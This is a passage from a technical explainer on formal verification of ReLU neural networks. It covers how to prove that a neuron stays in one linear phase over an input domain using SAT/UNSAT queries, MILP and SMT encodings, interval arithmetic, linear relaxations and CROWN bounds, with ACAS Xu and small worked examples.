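# Proving that a ReLU neuron always stays in one linear phase

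## ReLU networks and the questions a verifier answers

Neural network verification uses automated proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some range, including the infinitely many that testing leaves untried. Most verification work concerns the network's outputs, such as whether a collision-avoidance controller can ever report that all is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead, or whether a small change to a given image can change its label.

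A verifier, a program that decides whether a network can produce a stated behaviour, can also settle questions about a single neuron. Most of the networks that researchers verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Some ReLUs do only one of these, whatever the input. If a verifier proves this about a neuron, an engineer can replace the neuron with a linear function without changing what the network computes. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, call such neurons phase-redundant and use this replacement to shrink networks.

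### Networks and activations

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and returns another list. The layers usually alternate between two types. A weighted-sum layer multiplies values from earlier layers by constants (the weights), then sums the products and another constant (the bias). An activation layer then applies a function to each of these sums separately. The sum that enters a neuron's activation function is its pre-activation, z. Training fixes the weights and biases before verification begins, so z depends only on the network's input x.

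A ReLU computes y = max(z, 0), which is a piecewise-linear activation function. In general, such a function has breakpoints s₁, s₂, …, sₖ₊₁ that divide the range of z into k segments, and on the segment from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ the output is y = aᵢz + bᵢ. A ReLU has two segments, with y = 0 when z < 0 and y = z when z ≥ 0.

A neuron's phase is the linear segment it is in for a given input. A ReLU is active when its output equals its pre-activation and inactive when its output is zero. The two segments meet at z = 0, so the output there is the same in either phase. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) allows either phase at that point, while Lahav and Katz treat the neuron as active.

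Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use an example small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two hidden ReLUs and one output. The hidden pre-activations are x and −x, and the output is the sum of the two ReLU values. At x = 0.5 the first neuron is active, the second is inactive, and the output is 0.5. At x = −0.5 the phases swap and the output is again 0.5. So the network computes the absolute value of x. (Katz and colleagues describe the output as always identical to the input. That is true only for x ≥ 0, but the query they go on to solve stays in that range.)

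Now suppose x can only lie between 0 and 1. This set of permitted inputs is called the input domain, and it is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. On this domain, the first neuron's pre-activation never drops below zero and the second neuron's never rises above zero. Both neurons are fixed, meaning that each stays in one phase throughout the domain. On the wider domain from −1 to 1, neither neuron is fixed.

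### The verification problem

Let N be the network, P a set of constraints on its input and Q a set of constraints on its output. The verification problem is to decide whether an input x exists such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold.

The query has two possible answers. SAT, for satisfiable, means that such an input exists, and the solver returns it. UNSAT means that no such input exists in the domain. In the toy network, "x between 0 and 1, output at least 0.5" is SAT, with x = 0.5 as one witness. If the output condition is changed to "at least 1.5", the query is UNSAT.

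When the query is about safety, Q describes the *unsafe* outputs. A safety property is a claim about all inputs, and nobody can try all of them. But the claim is false exactly when at least one input breaks it, and a solver can search for that input. SAT therefore comes with a counterexample, and UNSAT means the property holds. Newcomers tend to read these answers backwards. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very small example, in which a function returns its input unchanged and the claim is that every input within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1. The input 0.99 refutes this claim.

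The field's annual competition uses the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that each specification defines a counterexample, so proving it unsatisfiable proves the property. Entrants read queries written in a common language, VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 could constrain only a network's inputs and outputs, which made queries about hidden neurons awkward. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds declarations for hidden layers, so a query can refer to an internal value directly.

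### Four kinds of solver

Verifiers for ReLU networks borrow nearly everything from four older technologies.

**Linear programming (LP).** A linear program is a set of linear inequalities over real-valued variables, together with a linear quantity to minimise. Often a verifier only has to check whether any point satisfies all the inequalities. It uses the quantity to minimise when computing the smallest or largest value that a neuron can take. The standard method is the simplex algorithm, which keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values outside their limits one at a time. It stops when every value is within its limits, or when some variable is out of range and no other variable can move to bring it back, which proves that no solution exists. Ehlers notes that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but that simplex is often faster in practice even though its worst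 case is exponential.

**Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP).** Here some of the variables must be whole numbers. That is enough to express a ReLU exactly. Take a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, and a very large constant M, and require

y ≥ 0,  y ≤ M·d,  z ≤ M·d,  −M·(1 − d) ≤ z − y ≤ M·(1 − d).

When d = 1, the last condition forces y = z, and the neuron is active. When d = 0, the conditions force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, and the neuron is inactive. Katz and colleagues use an equivalent version with two Boolean variables per ReLU. M must be larger than any value that z or y can reach, or the encoding excludes valid inputs. A MILP solver typically first lets d take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program, and then branches on the variables that have fractional values in the solution.

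A SAT solver works only on true-or-false variables. Its input is a list of clauses. Each clause requires at least one of its literals to be true, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The solver builds up an assignment and backtracks when the assignment violates a clause. Two techniques make this fast. In unit propagation, when all but one of a clause's literals are false, the solver sets the remaining one to true. In clause learning, the solver derives new clauses from the old ones to avoid reaching the same dead end twice. "SAT" is also the answer that all these solvers give when a solution exists.

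A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver couples a SAT solver to a procedure for another kind of constraint, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Each ReLU becomes an if-then-else constraint in which y equals z if z ≥ 0 and equals 0 otherwise. The SAT solver chooses phases, and the arithmetic procedure checks whether any real-valued input is consistent with them. Ehlers reports that the resulting problems are very difficult for general-purpose SMT solvers because they have to iterate through so many combinations of phases. He developed Planet, and Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, in response to this difficulty.

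The boundaries between the four have mostly disappeared in modern verifiers. Marabou, for example, began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes an SMT-style search over phases that runs on a built-in simplex engine or an external LP solver. Another mode skips that search and passes the whole problem to a commercial MILP solver. During the search, Marabou marks each ReLU as active, inactive or unfixed.

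### Why phases matter

The phases cause all of the difficulty. If we fix a phase for every ReLU in the network, each active neuron contributes the equation y = z and the condition z ≥ 0, and each inactive neuron contributes y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The network then reduces to a single linear map (plus a constant) from input to output, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. If P and Q are also linear, the whole question is one linear program.

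The catch is the number of choices. The toy network has two ReLUs and so four combinations. Take the query with x between 0 and 1 and an output of at least 1.5:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs left in the domain | Output | At least 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | no |
| inactive | active | x = 0 | −x | no |
| active | active | x = 0 | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 0 | no |

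All four linear programs are infeasible, so the answer is UNSAT. With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ programs of this kind. For n = 300 that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no computer will ever enumerate them. (The problem is NP-complete, so some bad cases are to be expected from any method.)

Proving that a neuron is fixed halves the number of phase combinations. In the toy example, a solver given both phases in advance would have had to check only the first row. A phase proof therefore makes every later query on the same domain easier, and it also permits a change to the network.

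### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if a counterexample exists whenever it answers SAT and none exists whenever it answers UNSAT. It is complete if it gives one of these answers to every query in finite time. These are roughly the definitions in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), but usage varies. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) requires only that a sound solver be correct when it answers "holds", makes the correctness of "violated" part of completeness, and treats termination as a third property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a method complete if it confirms every true property, and notes that other authors use different terms.

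For phase proofs, UNSAT answers matter more than SAT answers. Anyone can easily check a SAT answer by running the network on the input, as the organisers of the 2026 competition did with every counterexample that entrants submitted. There is no such easy test for an UNSAT answer, and if it is wrong, someone may alter a neuron that actually changes phase.

Incompleteness does much less harm. Many fast methods replace the true set of reachable values with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains nothing unsafe, neither does the true one, so the proof is valid. If the larger set does contain something unsafe, the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe values may not be reachable, and the method should return "unknown". The neuron is then left unfixed, and the network keeps a ReLU that may be unnecessary.

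Katz and colleagues prove that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete. Their completeness proof uses the enumeration above, splitting on every ReLU until none is undecided and then running simplex on each remaining case. Nobody would run the solver this way, but it shows that the procedure can always reach an answer in a finite number of steps. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program uses floating-point numbers, and they say that it does not guarantee soundness.

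### The ACAS Xu networks

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from the ACAS Xu family of networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft (the "ownship") how to turn when another (the "intruder") is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2GB, a concern for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks, which need less than 3MB.

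The table has seven input dimensions. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until loss of vertical separation (nine), determine which of 45 networks is used. Each network takes the other five dimensions as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the *lowest* score marks the best action. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

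Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, and later work has reused them ever since. The seventh says that one particular network, the one for a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", never advises a strong turn. It covers nearly the whole space of encounters:

| Input | Range in property 7 |
|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
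| Angle to intruder | −π to π radians |
| Intruder's heading relative to ownship | −π to π radians |
| Speed of ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

The first property is narrower. If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for "clear of conflict" should be at most 1500. P therefore requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, an ownship speed of at least 1,145 feet per second and an intruder speed of at most 60. Q is the violation, a score above 1500. In 2017 Reluplex returned UNSAT for 41 of the 45 networks, after about 110 hours in total, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7.

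Verifiers are now much faster. The 2026 competition included all ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks. This made 186 queries, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved every query, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Better hardware explains some of the speedup, but it also reflects most of a decade's work on algorithms.

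The ACAS Xu networks, however, still have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest image classifier in the same competition has 138 million, and a method that easily handles ACAS Xu may fail on a network of that size.

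## The query that asks whether a neuron can leave its segment

A phase proof must cover every input in the domain. As with a safety property, we give a verifier the negation of the claim, and the claim is proved if the verifier returns UNSAT.

### From the claim to the query

Let D be the input domain, and let z(x) be the pre-activation of the neuron in question when the network's input is x. The neuron is fixed in the segment from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ if

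sᵢ ≤ z(x) ≤ sᵢ₊₁ for every x in D.

The restriction to D is essential. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, point out that any ReLU with a non-zero weight is active for some values of its inputs and inactive for others. It stays in one phase only if the inputs that would put it in the other never reach it. For a neuron in the first layer, the box alone determines which inputs can reach it. (For the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the box allows each of 784 pixels a value between 0 and 1.) A deeper neuron receives whatever combinations of values the earlier layers can produce from that box, and these rarely have a simple description.

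The negation is:

there is an x in D with z(x) < sᵢ or z(x) > sᵢ₊₁.

Lahav and Katz use Marabou to check whether a neuron can leave its segment. This segment-membership query is UNSAT if and only if the neuron is fixed in that segment, and both directions are easy to prove.

Suppose the query is UNSAT. Then for every x in D, z(x) is neither below sᵢ nor above sᵢ₊₁, so it lies in the segment. The neuron is therefore fixed. Conversely, if the neuron is fixed, z(x) lies in the segment for every x in D, so neither inequality ever holds and the query has no solution.

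The verifier only needs to be sound for an UNSAT answer to prove that the neuron is fixed. The query is also UNSAT for every fixed neuron, so a complete verifier will find all of them, given enough time.

Serra and colleagues pose the same question as two optimisation problems. They find the smallest and largest values of z over D and check that both lie in the segment. The query is easier to answer because a solver can show that the maximum is below a breakpoint without finding its exact value, and can stop at the first input that leaves the segment.

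For an activation function with k segments, evaluating the network on any one input in D usually reduces the number of queries needed from k to one. If z falls strictly between two breakpoints on that input, only the segment between them can contain all the values of z over D.

### Handling the "or"

Some solvers accept only a conjunction, a list of constraints that must all hold at once. For these, the query becomes two:

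- Is there an x in D with z(x) < sᵢ?
- Is there an x in D with z(x) > sᵢ₊₁?

An input satisfies the original query exactly when it satisfies one of these two queries, so the neuron is fixed only if *both* are UNSAT. A script can safely stop at the first SAT, but not at the first UNSAT.

The alternative is to build the "or" into the network. Ehlers, whose solver Planet takes only conjunctions, notes that any Boolean combination of linear properties can become an extra output neuron, whose value is at least zero exactly when the combination holds. For a segment with two finite ends, a similar construction takes two extra ReLUs:

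t = max(sᵢ − z, 0) + max(z − sᵢ₊₁, 0).

At most one of the two terms is ever positive, so t is the distance from z to the segment, and the query is now the single inequality t > 0. This isn't obviously easier to solve, because the solver still has to check both sides of the segment, now as the phases of the two new ReLUs.

Other tools take the disjunction as it stands. Wu and colleagues list disjunctions among the constraints that Marabou accepts. The query language VNN-LIB 2.0 also has an "or", along with strict comparisons. If Z is a declared hidden layer, the condition that its entry 7 lies outside the segment from −1 to 1 is one line:

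`(assert (or (< Z[0,7] -1.0) (> Z[0,7] 1.0)))`

As Roy and colleagues define it, a hidden declaration refers to the output of a particular node in the model file. To constrain z, it has to name the node that computes the weighted sum rather than the ReLU node. The ReLU node's output is zero throughout the inactive phase, so it is the same for z = 0 and z = −5.

ReLUs avoid most of this trouble because each of their segments has only one finite end. The inactive segment runs from −∞ to 0, and no pre-activation can be below −∞, so one disjunct is impossible. That leaves:

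- To prove that a ReLU is always inactive, ask whether z can be above 0.
- To prove that it is always active, ask whether z can be below 0.

Lahav and Katz, in *Network Simplification*, the slides for a talk on their method, put the second of these in plain words, as a request for an input that makes the neuron's own input negative. In Marabou either query takes just one new bound on the variable for z. (Solvers based on linear programming can't express a strict inequality, so a small tolerance has to stand in for "above 0".)

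The two questions leave out z = 0, which is harmless because a ReLU outputs 0 there in either phase. Lahav and Katz's general query likewise lets a breakpoint belong to either segment. This is safe for any activation function whose segments meet at the breakpoints, but not for a step function that outputs −1 below zero and 1 from zero upwards. A proof that the step function's output is always −1 must also rule out z = 0.

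### A unit with three segments

Consider a clipped linear unit, which outputs −1 when z < −1, z itself when z is between −1 and 1, and 1 when z > 1. Its breakpoints are −1 and 1. Suppose its pre-activation is

z = 0.5u − 0.3v, with u and v both between −1 and 1.

At u = v = 0 the pre-activation z is 0, so if the neuron always stays in one segment, it must be the middle one. The query is whether z can be below −1 or above 1.

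The maximum of z is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, at u = 1 and v = −1, and the minimum is −0.8, at the opposite corner. Both disjuncts are therefore UNSAT, and the unit computes y = z on this domain. Finding these bounds didn't require a solver because z is linear in the inputs, so the sign of each weight determines which end of that input's range to use.

If u can now go up to 2, the minimum stays at −0.8, so "below −1" is still UNSAT. But u = 2 and v = −1 give z = 1.3, so "above 1" is SAT and the unit is not fixed.

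The UNSAT half is still worth keeping because it permanently rules out the lowest piece. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives an upper bound of K to the power U phase combinations for U undecided neurons with at most K possible pieces each. For ten clipped units, ruling out one of each unit's three pieces reduces this bound from 59,049 to 1,024.

### Only the neuron's predecessors matter

The pre-activation z of a hidden neuron depends only on the layers before it, so the query can leave out everything after the neuron, as well as the other neurons in its layer. This leaves a smaller network with z as its only output.

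Truncation doesn't change the answer. Every input in D produces exactly one value for each of the omitted neurons, so their equations can't exclude any input or admit a new one. This assumes that the query constrains only x and z. If it also contains a condition on the network's final outputs, it must keep the later layers.

Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, used this construction in a tool that looks for dead neurons, whose output is always zero. For each candidate, the tool builds a temporary network that ends at that neuron. How much this saves depends on depth. In an ACAS Xu network, with its six layers of 50 ReLUs, the sizes are:

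| Layer of the neuron | ReLUs in earlier layers | Phase combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
| 4 | 150 | about 10⁴⁵ |
| 5 | 200 | about 2 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 6 | 250 | about 2 × 10⁷⁵ |

For a neuron in the first layer, the corner calculation from the clipped unit is enough. For a neuron in the last hidden layer, truncation removes only the outputs and that layer's 50 ReLUs, so the query is nearly as large as one about the whole network.

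An ordinary verification query can also be turned into a phase query. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) adds a ReLU after a network's output, so that the old output becomes a pre-activation. The output can then exceed zero exactly when the new ReLU can be active. Phase queries are therefore no easier in general than ordinary verification queries, and the paper proves that checking whether a ReLU is fixed is NP-hard. Determining every neuron's phase exactly beforehand rarely makes sense when verifying just one property. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes identifying all inactive neurons exactly as almost equivalent to solving the original problem.

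The order of the queries matters too. Gokulanathan and colleagues go through the candidates layer by layer. Lahav and Katz remove each redundant neuron as soon as they find it, so a phase proof in layer 2 leaves one fewer ReLU in every query about layers 3 to 6. The replacement leaves all values on D unchanged, so the later queries keep their correct answers. (A wrong UNSAT would spread in the same way, because every later query would then be about a slightly different network.)

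The queries can also run in parallel, one per machine, as Gokulanathan and colleagues suggest. If they all start at once, none can use the phases that the others prove. A reasonable compromise is to go layer by layer, running each layer's queries in parallel. Neurons in the same layer don't appear in each other's truncated networks, so the solver loses no information. However, each layer must wait for the slowest query in the layer before it, which can take up to four hours under the limit used in both of these studies.

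### What a SAT answer tells us

A SAT answer comes with an input that puts z outside the segment. This rules out the segment. It does not show that the neuron changes phase, because the neuron might sit in another segment the whole time. For a ReLU, the two queries together settle the matter:

| Can z be above 0? | Can z be below 0? | The ReLU is |
|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | SAT | always inactive |
| SAT | UNSAT | always active |
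| SAT | SAT | variable |
| UNSAT | UNSAT | always at z = 0, so either phase fits |

Gokulanathan and colleagues ask only whether the neuron's output can be non-zero. A SAT answer there ends the neuron's candidacy, even though it may be always active and just as replaceable. Lahav and Katz's method looks for both kinds. (They also find some neurons that do change phase but whose effect later layers cancel, which takes a different query.)

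Two inputs are enough to show that a ReLU is variable, one that makes z positive and one that makes it negative, and random testing often finds them. Both groups therefore evaluate the network on many random inputs before they call the verifier. If every test has put z above zero, the first column of the table is already SAT and only the second query remains.

Serra and colleagues exploit this asymmetry further. Each input shows a phase for every neuron at once, so a single witness can eliminate many candidates. Their algorithm keeps two lists: neurons that no known input activates, and neurons that no known input deactivates. It then uses a MILP solver to find an input that puts as many listed neurons as possible into their unobserved phase. Those neurons are removed from their lists, and the process repeats. When the maximum number is zero, no input can produce any of the missing phases,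 so the neurons left on the first list are always inactive and those left on the second are always active.

With N neurons, this takes at most N + 1 rounds. The first input shows one phase of each neuron and leaves N phases unseen, and every later round except the last must reveal at least one of them. In practice, the algorithm runs all the rounds within one call to the solver. On networks trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, it was a median of 183 times faster than an earlier method that solved separate problems for each neuron. The drawback is that the problem must include the whole network from the start, which rules out truncation.

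A timeout proves nothing either way, and the neuron stays unfixed.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

So far "fixed" has meant fixed for every input in D. The literature contains three weaker claims that sound much the same. "Stable" can mean any of the first three claims below, and "almost stable" appears for a version of the last. All of them say that a neuron has one phase for every input in some set, and they differ only in the set:

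| Claim | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|
| Fixed on the domain | every x in D |
| Fixed near one input | every x within a small distance of a chosen input |
| Fixed under a condition | every x in D that also satisfies a property or an earlier case split |
| Constant on a sample | the inputs that someone has tried |

A claim that holds for a set of inputs also holds for every subset, but it may fail on a larger set, so shrinking the region can only help prove the claim. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) observes that an undecided neuron may become active or inactive as its bounds tighten, but a decided one never becomes undecided.

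Work on robustness verification, which concerns small changes to a given input, commonly claims that a neuron stays in one linear phase near that input. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) sorts neurons into always active, always inactive and undecided across all inputs within a given distance of one example, and drops the inactive ones from the calculation. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) also replaces the always-active ones with linear expressions. It cites a finding that more than half the neurons in common vision architectures can be inactive.

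A different image may have a different set of inactive neurons, so we can't conclude that half of such a network is dead. In the absolute-value network, with hidden pre-activations x and −x, both neurons are fixed within 0.1 of x = 0.5 and within 0.1 of x = −0.5. But each neuron has opposite phases in the two regions, so both are variable on the domain from −1 to 1.

Most complete verifiers search by case splits, and each split restricts the inputs under consideration. A neuron may stay in one phase on those inputs even if it doesn't on all of them. The verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes a phase for one neuron, then looks for others that must stay in one phase as a result, so that it doesn't have to split on them. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that replacing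 such a neuron with a linear function is sound at that node of the search tree. The replacement may be wrong at nodes where the assumption doesn't hold.

In the extreme case, the verifier assumes that a neuron's pre-activation is at most zero and then reports that the neuron is inactive, which only repeats the assumption. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* gives this example, and for that reason accepts only bounds from linear relaxations of the ReLUs and excludes methods such as β-CROWN, whose bounds use the split constraints.

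The property under verification can have the same effect. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) works through a small case with one input x between −2 and 2, two hidden ReLUs with pre-activations x and x + 1, and an output that is the sum of the two ReLU values. Without further conditions, the first pre-activation takes every value from −2 to 2. If the output must also lie between 1 and 1.02, x can't be negative, because a negative x gives an output below 1. The first neuron is therefore always active. For the remaining inputs the output is 2x + 1, so x is at most 0.01.

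Suppose someone then replaces this neuron with the identity function for all inputs. At x = −1, the original network outputs 0 + 0 = 0, but the altered one outputs −1 + 0 = −1. The altered network is wrong even though the phase was correct for the query that produced it.

Before its search begins, Planet computes a lower and an upper bound for every node by linear programming. Ehlers includes the property among the constraints to tighten the bounds, so a phase that Planet fixes at this stage may hold only for inputs that satisfy the property. Planet can still answer a segment-membership query correctly. If the property is "neuron A's pre-activation is above zero" and the final answer is UNSAT, then A is inactive on all of D. But if Planet marks another neuron B as active during the run, this proves only that B is active whenever A is.

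A verifier can safely drop the condition imposed by a split if both cases of the split put the neuron in the same phase, as Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. The two cases together cover every input, so the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds are valid for all inputs. For example, if z lies between 0.2 and 1 in one case and between 0.1 and 3 in the other, it lies between 0.1 and 3 overall, and the neuron is active. The result still depends on any property or earlier split that the verifier was assuming.

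*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls a neuron almost stable if it has the same phase on, say, at least 99% of a batch of sampled inputs. The method then changes the network by shifting the neuron's bias to make it fully stable. The sampled percentage is weak evidence that the original neuron's phase is fixed, and even one sample in the other phase proves that it isn't.

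Even if a neuron stays in the same phase on 100% of the sampled inputs, it is only a candidate for always staying there. Take a neuron with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, whose pre-activation is their sum minus 4.9. When all five inputs are 1, the pre-activation is 0.1 and the neuron is active. But it is active only near that corner of the box, in about one twelve-millionth of the volume. A test with 100,000 uniformly random inputs would miss this region more than 99% of the time, and the neuron would look dead.

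## Bounds that settle the query without a search

Random tests would almost certainly miss the one corner of the box where the five-input neuron becomes active. Simple arithmetic is enough to find it. When every input is 1, the sum is 5, and 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, which is positive. Similar arithmetic can often prove, without a search, that a neuron always stays in one phase.

Suppose we know two numbers l and u such that l ≤ z(x) ≤ u for every x in D. These are sound bounds on the pre-activation, and they needn't be tight. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. If l < 0 < u, the bounds don't settle the query, because the neuron may be variable or the bounds may be loose. Methods for computing l and u range from a single pass through the network to an exact optimisation that can take exponential time.

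### First-layer neurons

A neuron in the first layer computes z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Describe the box by its centre c and radius r, so that each xᵢ lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. The term wᵢxᵢ then lies within |wᵢ|rᵢ of wᵢcᵢ. As with the clipped unit, opposite corners of the box give the two extremes, so the exact range of z is

b + w·c − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ ≤ z ≤ b + w·c + Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ.

For the five-input neuron, every cᵢ and rᵢ is 0.5, so the range is −2.4 ± 2.5, or −4.9 to 0.1. Both ends are reachable, so a first-layer neuron is proved variable if its range includes both positive and negative values. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses no stronger method for this layer because these bounds are already exact.

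The formula is exact only when the input domain is a box. Serra and colleagues also tried a domain of MNIST images whose 784 pixel values had to sum to between 15 and 320. This constraint excludes the all-white corner of the box and many others, so the formula's bounds are still valid but may be loose.

### Interval arithmetic

Deeper neurons receive the outputs of earlier ReLUs. If a ReLU's pre-activation lies between l and u, its output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0). Interval arithmetic treats these output ranges as a new box, applies the same formula to the next layer, and repeats this to the end of the network. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

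The weakness is that the new box contains points the network can't produce. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and three first-layer neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), h₃ = ReLU(x).

The second layer has three more neurons, with these pre-activations:

- Neuron a: 1.5 − h₁ − h₂
- Neuron b: 0.25 + h₁ − h₃
- Neuron c: h₁ − 0.5

Each of h₁, h₂ and h₃ lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts neuron a between −0.5 and 1.5. To reach −0.5, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic also puts neuron b between −0.75 and 1.25, although h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so b is always 0.25. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes such combinations of values as individually feasible but not jointly realizable.

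The errors also accumulate across layers, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that the method over-approximates rapidly with depth. Suppose a third-layer neuron has pre-activation ReLU(a) − 0.3. If the bounds on neuron a are −0.5 and 1.5, the third-layer neuron's range is −0.3 to 1.2, which doesn't settle its phase. If we knew that a was never below 0.5, the range would be 0.2 to 1.2, and both neurons would always be active.

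### The linear relaxation

To do better, a method has to keep track of how the neurons depend on x. A linear program can do this for the weighted sums but not for a ReLU, whose graph has a bend in it. Ehlers replaces the graph with the smallest triangle that contains it. For a ReLU with pre-activation z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the triangle is

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

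The first two inequalities are the two pieces of the ReLU, extended. The third is the straight line joining the ends of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). Every true input-output pair satisfies all three. So do some false ones, and the worst error is at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). (A fixed neuron needs no triangle, since y = z or y = 0 is already linear.)

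Ehlers computes initial lower and upper bounds, l and u, for every neuron with interval arithmetic. He then minimises and maximises each neuron's value subject to all the inequalities in the linear program, which gives tighter bounds. Tighter bounds shrink the triangles that relax the ReLUs and so tighten the linear program, and the process can be repeated. These bounds are sound because the relaxation includes every possible behaviour of the network.

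In the example, the pre-activations of h₁ and h₂ both run from −1 to 1, so the third inequality gives

h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these two inequalities gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, since x cancels, so neuron a is at least 0.5 and always active. Linear programming can supply such a proof, as a list of inequalities and multipliers, for any bound it finds. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* stores the list as a certificate of the neuron's phase.

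Neuron b is harder. At x = 0, the triangle for h₁ allows 0.5 while the triangle for h₃ allows 0, so the relaxation permits a value of 0.75. With those two values swapped, it permits −0.25. Repeating the process doesn't help, because the bounds on x are already exact. The relaxation permits both results because each ReLU has its own triangle, and nothing requires h₁ and h₃ to sit at the same height in theirs.

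| Neuron | Interval arithmetic | Linear relaxation | True range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | fixed active by the relaxation |
| b | −0.75 to 1.25 | −0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 | fixed active, but needs a case split |
| c | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | variable |

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* tightens the relaxation with constraints on the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. Because neuron b is h₁ − h₃ + 0.25, a tight enough bound on h₁ − h₃ would settle its phase, but finding that bound amounts to answering the query.

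### What the linear programs cost

Bounding each neuron's range takes two linear programs, one for each end. For an ACAS Xu network, that is 500 programs, excluding the first layer. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this approach scales badly to deep and large networks.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compared bounds from linear programming with bounds from interval arithmetic on 1,080 trained networks. Linear programming raised the percentage of fixed neurons by only 5.5 percent on average, but the optimisation problems that used its bounds took 0.57 times as long (a geometric mean over the problems solved with both sets of bounds). Tighter bounds help even when they don't fix any more neurons, but they did not bring many more problems within the time limit.

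Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, avoids much of the computation by starting with interval arithmetic and running linear programs only for neurons that are still undecided. It also stops as soon as one bound settles the phase. On a small MNIST classifier, going straight to linear programming raised the average time spent on bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds and had almost no effect on the search that followed.

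There is also a cheaper way to use the triangles. Linear bound propagation places each neuron between two linear functions of the network's input, then finds their extremes with the centre-and-radius formula. CROWN, a widely used version, derives these functions by working backwards through the layers. For neuron a the lower function is

1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5,

the same answer as before, without a linear-programming solver.

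The triangle has one upper edge but two lower ones, and a single linear function can't follow both, so the method has to choose a lower bound. Any bound y ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. When we bound neuron b from above, using α = 0 or α = 1 for h₃ gives 1.25, no better than interval arithmetic, while α = 0.5 gives 0.75, which matches the linear program. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes. A bad slope can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic. For example, with α = 1, the lower bound on neuron c is −1.5 instead of −0.5. Computing both the linear and interval bounds and keeping the tighter one at each end is therefore sensible.

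### An exact encoding, and why it needs good bounds

A mixed-integer linear program removes the remaining error. The encoding with a single large constant M is correct, but Tjeng and colleagues use each neuron's own bounds in its place:

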